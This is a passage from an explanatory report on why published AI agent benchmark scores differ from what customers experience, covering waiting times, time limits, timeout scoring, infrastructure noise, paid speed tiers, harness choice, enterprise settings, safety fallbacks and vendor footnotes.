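| Time to first output | Shares it, but can shorten it by keeping one connection open |
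| Reasoning and writing | Shares it, but can pay for faster output or lower the effort |
| Tool calls and page loads | Avoids the chat product's tools, but waits for its own |
| Pauses for the user's approval | Avoids them if its software has permission in advance |
| Delivery of the finished file | Replaces the product's display with its own code |

An API caller may wait longer than a customer whose product uses the same model. Yu and Nathan (2026), in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API*, explain that OpenAI's API used to process the whole conversation again at every step. This hardly mattered when models produced about 65 tokens a second, but it held back a new coding model that produced over 1,000. With a persistent connection, the server keeps earlier steps in memory and processes only what is new. Early customers reported that their agents became up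 to 40 percent faster, and Codex soon moved most of its requests to the new method. A tester whose script opens a new connection for every step could therefore wait longer than a Codex customer.

Agents can also slow down as a long task goes on. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) studied agents that operate a desktop computer and found that late steps could take three times as long as early ones. Calls to the model for planning, reflection and judging caused most of the delay.

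The last two parts of the wait depend a lot on the person. If an agent asks for permission while the customer is at lunch, the task takes an hour longer. A tester who checks for finished work every five minutes adds two and a half minutes to the average recorded time. That is a large error for a product like ChatGPT Agent, which took about six minutes on a typical task in Toloka's test.

### Comparing speed

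Benchmarks usually leave out some of the time a customer would spend waiting. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measures the time from when the agent receives its instruction until it finishes or reaches a limit, excluding the time needed to start the virtual computer and the agent. *CheckerBench* (2026), in which agents write tools that find bugs in software, also subtracts recorded time in API queues. These rules make comparisons between agents fairer, but customers still have to wait in those queues.

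Agents that click and type are still much slower than people. *ComponentBench* (2026) gave them small tasks on single parts of a screen, such as a menu or a date picker. The fastest set-up took 3.7 times as long as a person, and the slowest took 21.5 times as long, or 72 seconds per successful task. *OSExpert* (2026) found that agents took about 5 to 50 times as long as experts on longer professional tasks.

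Vendors sometimes lower the default reasoning effort to give faster answers, as Anthropic did with Claude Code and OpenAI with GPT-5 Thinking. But lower effort can make an agent slower and less accurate. Aggarwal and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 50 desktop tasks at different levels of effort. At low effort, it scored 33.6 percent and took an average of 492 seconds per task. At medium effort, it scored 57.6 percent and took 268 seconds. The agent wrote more text at medium effort, but it called the model 33 times per task instead of 56 because it wasted fewer steps on actions that didn't work.

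The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, by contrast, scored 91.6 percent on the same tasks at both low and medium effort, but medium took 250 seconds instead of 127. On a harder set of tasks, medium effort raised its score from 35.3 to 59.9 percent. A tester can't assume the default setting is the fastest or the best without trying others on similar tasks.

Faster computers don't always shorten the wait either. Aggarwal and colleagues built a system that returned screenshots almost immediately, which cut the desktop's processing time from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3. But GPT-6 Astra's score barely changed, and it took longer overall, 99.0 seconds instead of 89.5. After the agent chose "Save As", for example, the screenshot arrived before the dialog had opened, so the agent had to request another one.

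### How a time limit changes the score

Suppose an agent can solve 60 of 100 tasks. It solves 45 of them within 10 minutes, another 10 in 10 to 15 minutes, and the other 5 later. With a 15-minute limit, it scores 55 percent. If the service slows down so that everything takes 1.5 times as long, a task that used to take 10 minutes takes 15. The agent uses the same model and can still solve the same 60 tasks, but it now completes only the first 45 in time and scores 45 percent.

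This assumes that every part of the wait slows down equally. If only the model slows down, and it accounts for 60 percent of the time on each task, each task takes 1.3 times as long. The agent then completes the tasks that used to take about 11.5 minutes or less, so it scores between 45 and 55 percent.

A slowdown can also change which product scores higher. A competing agent that solves 50 tasks, all within five minutes, scores five points below this agent on the fast day and five points above it on the slow day.

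The effect is large in some real tests. *ClawBench* (2026) gave agents 153 everyday online tasks with a limit of 30 minutes.

| Model | Median time (seconds) | 90th percentile (seconds) | Runs that timed out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 593 | 1,829 | 17.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 621 | 1,233 | 5.2 |
| GLM-5 | 1,734 | 1,835 | 48.4 |

Sonnet had a slightly shorter median time than Qwen but timed out more than three times as often, because its slowest runs were much slower. Reporting only the medians would have hidden this. GLM-5 timed out on nearly half its runs, so its score could change a lot with a different time limit or a slower server.

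Time limits matter less when few tasks come near them. In *AgenticDataBench* (2026), a test of data analysis, fewer than 0.6 percent of tasks exceeded the overall limits on time or steps. Rerunning a sample of failed tasks with higher limits didn't significantly improve the scores, because the agents mostly kept repeating unproductive steps. The sample had at most ten tasks, so this is weak evidence, but it shows that an agent that times out wouldn't always have succeeded with more time.

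Terminal-Bench 4.0 goes further and gives every task eight hours, a limit the best models rarely or never exceed. This removes most of the effect of slow service, but it also makes the score less relevant to a customer who needs an answer in 15 minutes.

Slowness can cause an agent to fail even without an official time limit. A website may sign the agent out before it finishes a form, or the last ticket may sell while the agent is comparing prices. Pages and downloads also change between tests. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) reported that outside software or data had changed for nine of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 since that version was created.

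### Counting the timeouts

Benchmarks also differ in how they score a run that reaches the time limit. *TML-Bench* (2026), which gives agents 4, 10 or 20 minutes to build a prediction model, marks a late run as a timeout even if the agent has already produced a file. Terminal-Bench grades whatever the agent has done by then. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), 11.8 percent of the graded timeouts passed. A customer might well be happy with a finished spreadsheet even if the agent was still checking it when time ran out.

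Leaving timeouts out of the score can make a slow agent look better than a fast one. In the invented example, suppose that 35 tasks time out on the slow day, including the 15 that the agent could have solved with more time. If the tester drops those 35, the agent scores 45 out of 65, or 69 percent, which is higher than the 60 percent it would get with unlimited time.

A score that excludes timeouts can cover very few tasks. In *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, one comparison included only the seven tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 had finished in time at all six effort settings. At maximum effort, it passed six of them (85.7 percent). *PersonaCodeBench* warns that these tasks may have been easier than the ones that timed out, and its main score gives timeouts no credit.

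### Infrastructure noise

Agents can run out of memory as well as time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measures how much the computer that runs an agent's programs can change its score. Anthropic noticed that its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6 percent of tasks failed because of faults in its computing cluster. Its system stopped a task as soon as it used more than the recommended memory, whereas the leaderboard's system allowed short peaks above that amount.

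Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limit, using the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time.

| Resource limit | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors (%) | Success rate compared with strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8 | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1 | No clear difference (p = 0.40) |
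| No limit | 0.5 | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Giving the agent up to three times the recommended memory mostly prevented crashes on tasks it would have failed anyway. With more than that, the agent could try approaches that needed a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages, and its success rate rose faster than the errors fell. In a second experiment, on 227 problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

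Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of differences below 3 points on such leaderboards unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. The experiment used API-style coding tests, but consumer products also run agents on computers with limited memory. When Shlok examined ChatGPT Work, Pro accounts had more memory than Plus accounts, so the subscription tier could affect scores on memory-heavy tasks even if both plans used the same model.

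Anthropic also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the API was slower when it was busy. It calls this observation anecdotal and didn't measure the effect. This is consistent with the company's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand, since the same model can fail more tasks under a time limit when it answers more slowly. The Stanford audit found that the time of day had almost no effect, but it used short questions, which a model would rarely fail because of a slow server.

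### Paying for a shorter wait

The main speed options in late 2026 were faster service from OpenAI or Anthropic and slower, discounted service from OpenAI.

| Option | Who can use it | Advertised speed | Price compared with standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Fast mode | API customers | Up to 2.5 times standard | 2 times for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI Flex | API customers | Slower, sometimes unavailable | Half for GPT-5.6 models |
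| ChatGPT Fast mode | Pro subscribers, among others | No guaranteed speed | Uses the plan's allowance 2.5 times as fast |
| ChatGPT Ultrafast | Pro 500 and eligible Enterprise and Edu plans | No guaranteed speed | Uses the Pro 500 allowance 8 times as fast for GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic Fast mode | API customers | Up to 2.5 times the output speed | A premium: $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Opus 5.5 |

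OpenAI's Fast mode was called priority processing until 30 July 2026. OpenAI's *Fast mode* warns that if a developer's traffic grows too quickly, some requests may drop to standard speed. The reply records which service level handled the request, so a tester can check afterwards. Anthropic's API usually returns an error instead of slowing down without warning. Maginative's *OpenAI Introduces 'Flex Processing'* lists model evaluation among the intended uses of Flex, but a tester who chooses Flex to save money will get waiting times that most customers wouldn't.

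OpenAI introduced Ultrafast for API customers in August. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) advertised GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 14 times the standard speed, or 750 tokens a second, on hardware from the chip company Cerebras. In ChatGPT, the $500 Pro plan now includes Ultrafast for GPT-6 Astra and other models. The $200 plan includes it only for GPT-6.2 Sol in Codex, and the $100 plan doesn't include it, according to OpenAI. Someone whose allowance covers 80 Astra tasks at standard speed could expect to complete about 10 with Ultrafast before needing to buy credits.

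Faster output shortens only part of the wait. Suppose a 10-minute task consists of 6 minutes of reasoning and writing, 3 minutes of tools and page loads, and 1 minute of waiting for approval. At 2.5 times the output speed, the reasoning and writing take 2.4 minutes and the whole task takes 6.4. At 14 times the speed, the task still takes about 4.4 minutes. Anthropic's *Fast mode* says the gain is mainly in output speed, not in the time before the first output, so an agent that makes many short calls will benefit less.

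Buying a faster option can change the answers if it also changes the model. Anthropic says that its Fast mode runs the same model with no change in ability. OpenAI also describes Ultrafast as the same model at a higher speed. OpenAI's *Speed*, an older guide to Codex, distinguishes Fast mode, which sped up GPT-5.4, from GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a separate fast model that was less capable. Switching to Spark would have changed the answers as well as the wait.

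These descriptions come from the vendors, and different servers can introduce faults, as Anthropic's did in August and September 2025. A tester can check the descriptions by running the same tasks at both speeds without a time limit. If the two sets of scores match, any difference under a time limit comes from the wait. In the earlier example, a 20-minute task would miss the 15-minute limit. If the model accounts for 60 percent of that time, Fast mode could cut the total to 12.8 minutes, and the agent would gain a point even though its work was no better.

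### What to report about time

A report should say exactly what started and stopped the clock, for example "from pressing Send to opening the finished file", and whether the time includes queues, approvals and reruns. It should also give the speed option, the dates, and the hours with a time zone. Testers should spread the runs over several days, as Anthropic recommends for public coding tests. They should say where the tester and the agent's computer are, since distance adds a little time to every step and websites may show different pages in different countries. Location can also limit the speed options. For example, OpenAI doesn't offer Fast mode for GPT-6 Astra to API customers who need their data to stay in the EU.

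The median shows the typical wait, and the 90th percentile shows how long the slow cases take. The report should also state the time limit, how many tasks reached it, and whether those tasks were counted as failures, graded on the unfinished work, or left out of the score.

Publishing the finishing time of every task is better still, because readers can then apply their own limits. In the invented example, they could work out scores of 45 percent at 10 minutes, 55 percent at 15 and 60 percent with no limit. *CheckerBench* applied limits from 10 to 50 minutes of working time to runs that had already finished. This method can't show how an agent would have worked if it had been given a shorter deadline, so a buyer with a strict deadline should still run some tasks under that limit.

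## What developers and enterprises run

Enterprises use agents in three main ways. They buy managed seats in the chat product, connect a vendor's agent to their own files and business software, or build their own system on the API.

### Three arrangements

| Who sets it | Managed seats | Vendor's agent on company data | System built on the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Employee, from the list administrators allow | Vendor, sometimes with a choice for the employee | Developer, in each request |
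| Reasoning effort | Employee, within the workspace's limits | Vendor or employee, depending on the product | Developer |
| Tools | Vendor supplies them; administrators allow or block them | Vendor supplies connectors; the firm chooses which to use | Developer |
| Context | Employee's prompts and files, plus stored memory | The same, plus company data the employee may see | Developer's code |
| Retries | Employee, by asking again | Agent during the task, employee afterwards | Developer's code |

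The first two columns overlap, because ChatGPT Work comes with a seat and can also connect to a company's apps. Other agents are mainly for working with company data. The AI testing company Artificial Analysis describes two of them in *一般業務向けAIエージェントの比較*, its Japanese-language comparison of office agents. Google's Gemini Enterprise has ready-made connectors to Google Workspace, Microsoft 365, Salesforce and other business software, and its search shows employees only what they have permission to see. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork runs inside the firm's own Microsoft 365 cloud and works across Outlook, Teams, Excel and other Office apps, pausing to ask questions and get approval.

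The supplier task from earlier would go differently in Gemini Enterprise. The agent might find half the email addresses in the firm's old correspondence, which testers of the consumer product don't have. But it couldn't click through a supplier's website, because Gemini Enterprise has no browser automation. Google's paid consumer plans do offer that in some countries. A test of the consumer product could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well the agent would do for this firm, depending on where the addresses are.

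Retries matter because a developer's code can run the same task three times overnight and keep a version that passes a check, while an employee with a seat has to notice that a spreadsheet is bad and ask again.

### What administrators decide

In ChatGPT Enterprise, administrators give access to models by role. An employee with two roles can use any model that either role allows. Administrators can also choose the workspace's default model, but according to OpenAI this doesn't give anyone access to a model their role excludes. Some workspaces also have a setting for whether ChatGPT can switch a question to reasoning automatically. Two people at the same firm can therefore get different answers from ChatGPT Enterprise because of their administrators' settings.

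GPT-6 Astra was off by default in eligible Enterprise workspaces at launch, even at firms that had turned on early access to new models, because that setting didn't carry over. OpenAI has a two-week preview for administrators but didn't offer one for Astra, and access didn't turn on automatically after two weeks. A test of Astra on a $100 Pro account would have shown what that subscriber got, but not what a firm got if its workspace owner hadn't turned the model on.

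The Business plan for smaller firms leaves more to each employee. When GPT-6 reached Business workspaces in autumn 2026, employees who had selected "Latest" moved to GPT-6, while those who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on the older model. A Premium seat includes 50 messages a week to the Pro models in Chat, roughly 14 times the Standard seat's allowance of 15 a month. The firm's spending decisions may also determine whether a long task finishes. According to OpenAI, employees who use up their allowance in Work or Codex can continue only if the firm has bought credits and its spending controls permit it.

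Managed seats can also be better than consumer accounts. OpenAI advertises virtually unlimited messages to eligible base models on the Enterprise plan, so employees are less likely to hit the limits that interrupt a test on Plus.

### How firms build their own agents

The best evidence on systems that firms build themselves comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026). Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams with an agent in production or a pilot, and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Each interview lasted 30 to 90 minutes, and at least three researchers independently sorted the notes into themes. The main results use the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilots. All 47 survey questions were optional, so some percentages are based on only a few dozen answers.

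Pan and colleagues recruited people through AI events and their professional networks, and companies could decline to take part, so the sample probably overrepresents capable, enthusiastic teams. The researchers advise against reading the percentages as fixed rates for the whole industry.

Most of these teams used the same models as consumers. Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams relied on closed models, mainly Claude and GPT, and 14 used models without any further training. Almost everything around the model was different, though. Seventeen teams had written their own harness with direct calls to the API. (In the survey, 61 percent used a ready-made framework, so this may be more common among the mature systems in the interviews.)

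Sixteen of the 20 systems followed a fixed workflow. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each step but can't change the order. In the survey, 68 percent of systems ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47 percent for fewer than five.

Agents on public benchmarks run for much longer. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude CodeとCursor CLI*, a 2026 comparison of two coding products, Claude Code with Opus 5 averaged 153 turns per task. The comparison with firms' own agents is imperfect because coding tasks are unusually long, a "turn" may not be the same as a "step", and firms may have let agents run for longer since 2025. Still, a test that lets an agent work alone until it finishes measures an ability that many of these firms had chosen not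 to use.

People also check the results. Seventy-four percent of the survey respondents used human review, 52 percent had a model judge the output, and 42 percent used fixed rules; many combined them. Only 31 people answered this question, so the margin of error on the 74 percent is about 15 points. When people review the output, the final error rate depends on them as well as on the agent. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 insurance forms right and the reviewer catches 15 of the 20 mistakes. Only five bad forms reach the insurer, but the firm has to pay someone to read all 100.

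Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark of their own. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare how two versions perform with different users. These teams have no systematic way to check whether a published score holds for their own tasks.

Most firms didn't mind waiting for an agent to respond. Of the 53 people who answered, 66 percent said their system could take minutes or longer. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background, and some saved up requests and processed them hourly or overnight. The teams said that even agents that took minutes were about ten times as fast as the people who did the work before. Only five teams, including those with voice agents, needed answers in real time. A consumer test that penalises an agent for taking eight minutes instead of four may therefore measure something most of these firms don't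 care about.

Firms can also be slow to change models. Some interviewed teams found that a new model broke prompts and workflows tuned to the old one, and one team kept older models running alongside newer ones. That team's customers may still have been using a model that consumers could no longer select.

### One model in several harnesses

Most of these teams write their own harness, so they need to know how much of a tested score comes from the vendor's harness. Artificial Analysis ran Claude Opus 4.7 at medium effort in three coding harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, the command-line version of Cursor, and the open-source OpenCode. The results below combine Artificial Analysis's figures for Claude Code and Cursor with the OpenCode figures from its *Claude Code vs. Opencode*. The index is the average of the three benchmarks.

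| Harness | Index | DeepSWE (%) | Terminal-Bench v2 (%) | SWE-Atlas-QnA (%) | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 40 | 27 | 71 | 23 | $1.68 | 6.3 |
| Cursor CLI | 45 | 32 | 71 | 34 | $2.68 | 13.6 |
| OpenCode | 50 | 40 | 75 | 35 | $2.93 | 12.2 |

Anthropic's model did worst in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, but it also finished in about half the time. Claude Code could also reach 50 at maximum effort, at $5.63 and 15.7 minutes per task. So "medium effort" meant quite different amounts of work in different harnesses, and a developer who wanted the extra ten points could get them more cheaply by switching to OpenCode than by raising the effort. The choice of harness mattered much less for terminal work, where the three harnesses were within four points of each other.

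*PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office workflows in several languages, found the opposite. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 92.3 percent of the tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code but only 69.8 percent in OpenAI's Codex. Opus 4.7 also did best in Claude Code, with 79.7 percent against 61.2 in Codex. The score of GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, varied by less than one point across the harnesses. A vendor's harness is therefore sometimes, but not always, the best one for its models.

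The choice of harness sometimes affects cost far more than success rate. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. For each model, success rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, and only the largest difference was clearly larger than chance would explain. But one harness used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Developers pay for every token, while consumers on a subscription might notice the difference only when they reach a usage limit.

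*Beyond the Model* (2026) has some evidence that the harness matters less as models improve. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the elaborate OpenHands harness beat a minimal one by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 points with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet. The pattern was less regular for DeepSeek's models. But the 22-point gap for Opus 4.8 on *PolyWorkBench* shows that a much newer model can still depend heavily on its harness on some tasks.

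### A plain harness against the chat apps

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* provides the comparison most relevant to the question of consumer tests. It uses a 220-task version of GDPval, a set of work tasks that OpenAI wrote with experienced professionals. The tasks come from 44 occupations and require the agent to produce documents, slides, diagrams or spreadsheets. Artificial Analysis tested models in Stirrup, its own open-source harness, which provides a command line and web browsing, and also tested several chat apps on paid plans. It then compared pairs of results without showing which system had produced them, and calculated Elo ratings, as used in chess.

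The side rated d Elo points higher should win a share of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of comparisons. The last column applies this formula to the June 2026 ratings.

| Model | In Stirrup | In the chat app | Gap | Expected wins for Stirrup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1452 | 1319 (Claude Pro) | 133 | 68 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1227 | 1149 (ChatGPT Plus) | 78 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1184 | 972 (Google AI Pro) | 212 | 77 |
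| Grok 4 | 989 | 882 (SuperGrok) | 107 | 65 |

All four models did better in Stirrup, each by more than the margins of error. Opus 4.5 in the Claude app rated about the same as the smaller, cheaper Sonnet 4.5 in Stirrup (1317), so a developer who judged Opus by the app would have underestimated it considerably. The four models ranked in the same order in both columns, though, so a buyer who only wanted to know which vendor was ahead would have got the right answer from either.

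The ratings don't show why the apps did worse. The apps may have used less effort, stopped earlier or had trouble producing the right kind of file. Artificial Analysis also designed Stirrup and this version of the test, so the harness may suit the tasks unusually well.

The bigger problem is that the results are old. All four models came out in 2025, and the app results don't cover ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched in July 2026 for this kind of task. The gap could now be smaller or even reversed. The comparison is good evidence that a chat app can do much worse than the same model in a simple harness, but subtracting 133 points from a current API result isn't a reliable way to predict an app's result.

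### Whether the best model stays the best

A firm that builds its own system may only need to know which model to choose, in which case the vendor's score doesn't have to carry over exactly. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) examined whether agent tests can be used to make that choice. They reanalysed results from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which ran many models in several harnesses on nine benchmarks, including coding, web browsing and customer service.

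Hardy and colleagues measure reliability from 0 to 1, where 1 means the ranking would stay the same if someone repeated the evaluation under new but similar conditions. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems (a particular model in a particular harness), but ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 across benchmarks for the models themselves. These tests are therefore very reliable for comparing finished products, but much less reliable for choosing a model to put into a different harness.

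More tasks hardly help. In simplified notation, their formula for the reliability of a model ranking is

M ÷ (M + T/t + H/h + E/(t × h))

where M is how much the models really differ, T is how much their relative standing changes from task to task, H is how much it changes from harness to harness, and E is the remaining variation. The test uses t tasks and h harnesses. With a huge number of tasks, T/t and E/(t × h) disappear but H/h stays. If H is as large as M, a test in one harness can't get above a reliability of 0.5, however many tasks it has. With four harnesses, the ceiling is 0.8. On the actual leaderboard, Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an infinite number of similar tasks would add at most about 0.10.

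These estimates are rough because each of the nine benchmarks used only two or three harnesses. Other tests also show that rankings can change. *When Agents Fail* (2026) compared models and harnesses on six benchmarks and found reversals within a single benchmark. The Chinese model Kimi, run in Codex, scored below its baseline on a set of coding tasks but above it on another benchmark, LOCA-Bench. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of scientific work, four models ran in both Claude Code and Codex. The same harness helped some models and hurt others, so none of the four could be scored meaningfully without naming the harness.

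A firm should also check whether a leaderboard shows average or best results. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* lists the accuracy of the best run for each combination of model and harness, so a firm that runs each task once can expect somewhat lower accuracy.

### How a firm's own system can do better

The simplest advantage is being able to run a model routinely at high effort. In Claude Code, Opus 5 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's coding index at low effort, 62 at medium and 67 at "xhigh", the second-highest setting. Going from medium to xhigh raised the cost per task from $3.14 to $8.23, and maximum effort cost still more but scored only 66. Pan and colleagues found that firms often considered such costs negligible next to the wages of the doctors or engineers whose time the agent saved. A consumer plan may offer the same settings, but a firm can use the expensive ones for every task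 without running out of allowance.

Retries help too, if the system can detect failures. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks, and an automatic check catches 30 of the 40 failures without rejecting any good results. If a second attempt succeeds on 10 of those 30, the system completes 70 tasks. A chat customer could do the same by hand, but would have to read all 100 results to find the failures.

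An agent's work is easier to check in some fields than in others. A coding agent can compile the program and run its tests, but one insurance team that Pan and colleagues interviewed learned of mistakes only later, from financial losses or delayed approvals. A firm using a coding agent can therefore use retries to score well above the consumer product, while the insurance firm may gain very little from them.

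A second model can also do the checking. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five harnesses on 156 cases involving banking conduct rules. The harness with a reviewer step did best, with an average of 92.1 percent of cases correct. The lowest average, 87.3 percent, came from a harness in which the agent had to search for the bank's policy. Qwen 3.8 Flash Next got 93.6 percent of cases right with the reviewer step and 82.1 percent when it had to search, a difference of 18 cases. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the harness made no clear difference.

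Connecting an agent to the right company documents gives it an advantage over the consumer product only if it finds and reads them. The study is slightly too small to establish how much the effect differs between models (p = 0.07), so a bank would have to test its own combination.

### How it can fall short

A developer who calls the API gets the model but has to replace everything the vendor built around it, known as the harness. According to the survey article *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), vendors' reported coding scores with their own harnesses were 2 to 4 percent higher than the best open-source results with Claude and Gemini models of the same generation. The article attributes the gap to better prompts, choosing among several candidate answers and more computing. Vendors choose which results to publish, so the true advantage may be smaller. But few firms will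 build a harness as good as the best open-source one, and a weak harness can lower scores by far more than 4 percent. The article lists GPT-4o scores from 23.2 to 38.8 percent with different harnesses.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) shows one way a harness can lower a model's accuracy. It studied agents on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code. When something broke, agents in Codex fixed it directly 82 percent of the time. Agents in CORE-Agent, a harness built on an open-source library, did so 49 percent of the time and otherwise tried a workaround. Failed workarounds explained most of CORE-Agent's lower accuracy.

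Even a default value can matter. Stirrup stops an agent after 30 turns unless the developer changes the limit, according to Artificial Analysis' *Core Concepts*. That's plenty for many office tasks, but it would cut off most coding tasks like those on which Opus 5 averaged 153 turns, and the developer might blame the model.

Sometimes the API doesn't have the newest model yet. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it was available only in ChatGPT and Codex because of safety concerns. The API followed the next day, according to SemiAnalysis' *the coding assistant breakdown more*. A one-day delay makes no difference to most firms, but the gap mattered more with Z.ai's GLM-5.4 in November. Amplifying's *Coding Models Index* lists that model as part of Z.ai's subscription for coders, while Z.ai described the public API only as forthcoming. A test of the subscription would have accurately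 shown what individual programmers got, but firms couldn't yet build on the model through the public API.

### Safeguards and limited access

Claude Fable 5.2 is on Anthropic's standard API at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so any developer can pay to use it. But another model may answer some requests sent to Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the November 2026 version of the test, lists Fable 5.2 with the label "Default Fallback". Anthropic's fallback for Fable 5 sent questions on some sensitive topics to a less capable model, and the label suggests that Artificial Analysis left a similar fallback on when testing Fable 5.2.

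The fallback probably matters very little for office work, since stage plans and spreadsheets rarely touch on sensitive topics. But if a fifth of a cybersecurity firm's requests set off the fallback, the other model does a fifth of its work, and a score from office tasks doesn't measure the quality of that part. If a vendor approves the firm for a version with looser safeguards, the public score doesn't describe its system either, because the tested version has stricter ones.

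Safeguards can also tighten after a test. Artificial Analysis notes on its coding comparison that one endpoint has filtered more content for safety reasons since the benchmark ran. Its newer *Coding Agent Benchmarks* reports how often a provider or model refuses a task for safety reasons, separately from the main score. For a firm whose ordinary work may trigger safety filters, that refusal rate may matter more than a few points on the main score.

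## How to read a published score

Vendors usually put the test conditions for a headline score in footnotes, and those conditions often determine whether a customer could get the same result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch post, has 17 footnotes and a general note under the tables. According to the general note, each score is the highest the model achieved at any effort level, and OpenAI ran its own models in its research environment or through the API. OpenAI also warns there that ChatGPT may give slightly different output because its system prompt and tools differ.

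OpenAI says in a footnote that the figures for the older GPT-5.6 Sol describe the version in the API, Codex and ChatGPT Work, and that the version in Chat is "slightly different". Outsiders could previously only suspect this difference.

### The best score at any effort level

The highest effort level doesn't always give the highest score. The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 reported in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) that in November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 78.3 percent at extra-high effort and 77.6 percent at maximum effort on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 corrects an earlier statement that the model did best on Vending-Bench at maximum effort, when it had done best at high effort.

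A score chosen as the best of several results tends to be too high, because the choice favors lucky runs. Suppose a model performs equally well at five effort levels, and its total score at each level has a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run. The best of the five scores will be about 1.7 points too high on average. The bias is smaller if one level is clearly better than the others.

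Developers can reproduce this method by running their own tasks at every effort level and keeping the best one. At launch, GPT-6 Astra cost them $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. *GPT-6 Astra Review*, a personal blog post, reports that the model's default effort in the API is low, so a developer who doesn't set the effort gets worse results than the table shows.

Other conditions apply only to particular benchmarks.

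| Condition in OpenAI's post | Where it applies | Who could reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra coding instructions, similar to those in Codex | FrontierCode 1.1 | API customers, by copying the published text; Codex users get similar instructions anyway |
| Two changed harness settings | ARC-AGI-3 | API customers who use the same harness settings |
| No production safeguards | ExploitBench, ExploitGym | No ordinary customer |
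| No six-hour time limit | ExploitGym | API customers can lift the limit, but not the safeguards |
| Private tasks | Internal design, data science and database tests | Nobody outside OpenAI |

Safeguards matter most in interpreting Astra's score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The version OpenAI released refuses to write such attacks, so ordinary subscribers and developers should expect it to refuse the same tasks. The score helps readers judge how dangerous the model could be, but it is of little use in deciding whether to buy it.

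A limit can also make a new model look better by holding back the old one. On a newer set of attack tasks, OpenAI lists 39.0 percent for Astra and 5.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says in a footnote that the benchmark's 300-turn limit held Sol back and that real customers wouldn't have this limit. The footnote also gives a score of 11.5 percent for Sol when it hit fewer limits, but the table uses the 5.5 percent score.

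### Reading the GPT-6.2 comparison

OpenAI mainly compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) repeats the company's figures for Agents' Last Exam, on which Astra scored 5.5 points higher at 5 percent of the cost. Fable's score excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model replaced it.

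极客公园 presents this exclusion as small print that helps OpenAI. That may be unfair, because Newsroom America describes it as a feature of Fable's leaderboard results. The exclusion could also have either raised or lowered Fable's score. Suppose the test had 109 tasks and Fable scored 72.8 percent on the 100 that remained. Across all 109, a Fable customer would have got 75.0 percent if the fallback model had passed all nine excluded tasks, and 66.8 percent if it had failed them all.

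The competitor chosen for comparison matters more to a buyer. 极客公园 points out that OpenAI's chart includes Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but the text never mentions that model. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 77.4 percent at $4.60 per task, compared with $4.47 for Astra, so Astra led its closest competitor by less than one point at about the same price.

A benchmark can change while keeping the same name. In September, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam. In November, it put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra, which implies a score of about 73.1 percent for the older model. The benchmark, its scoring or the set-up presumably changed in between. A reader who compared GPT-6 Astra's September score with GPT-6.2 Astra's November score would think the new model had gained 19 points.

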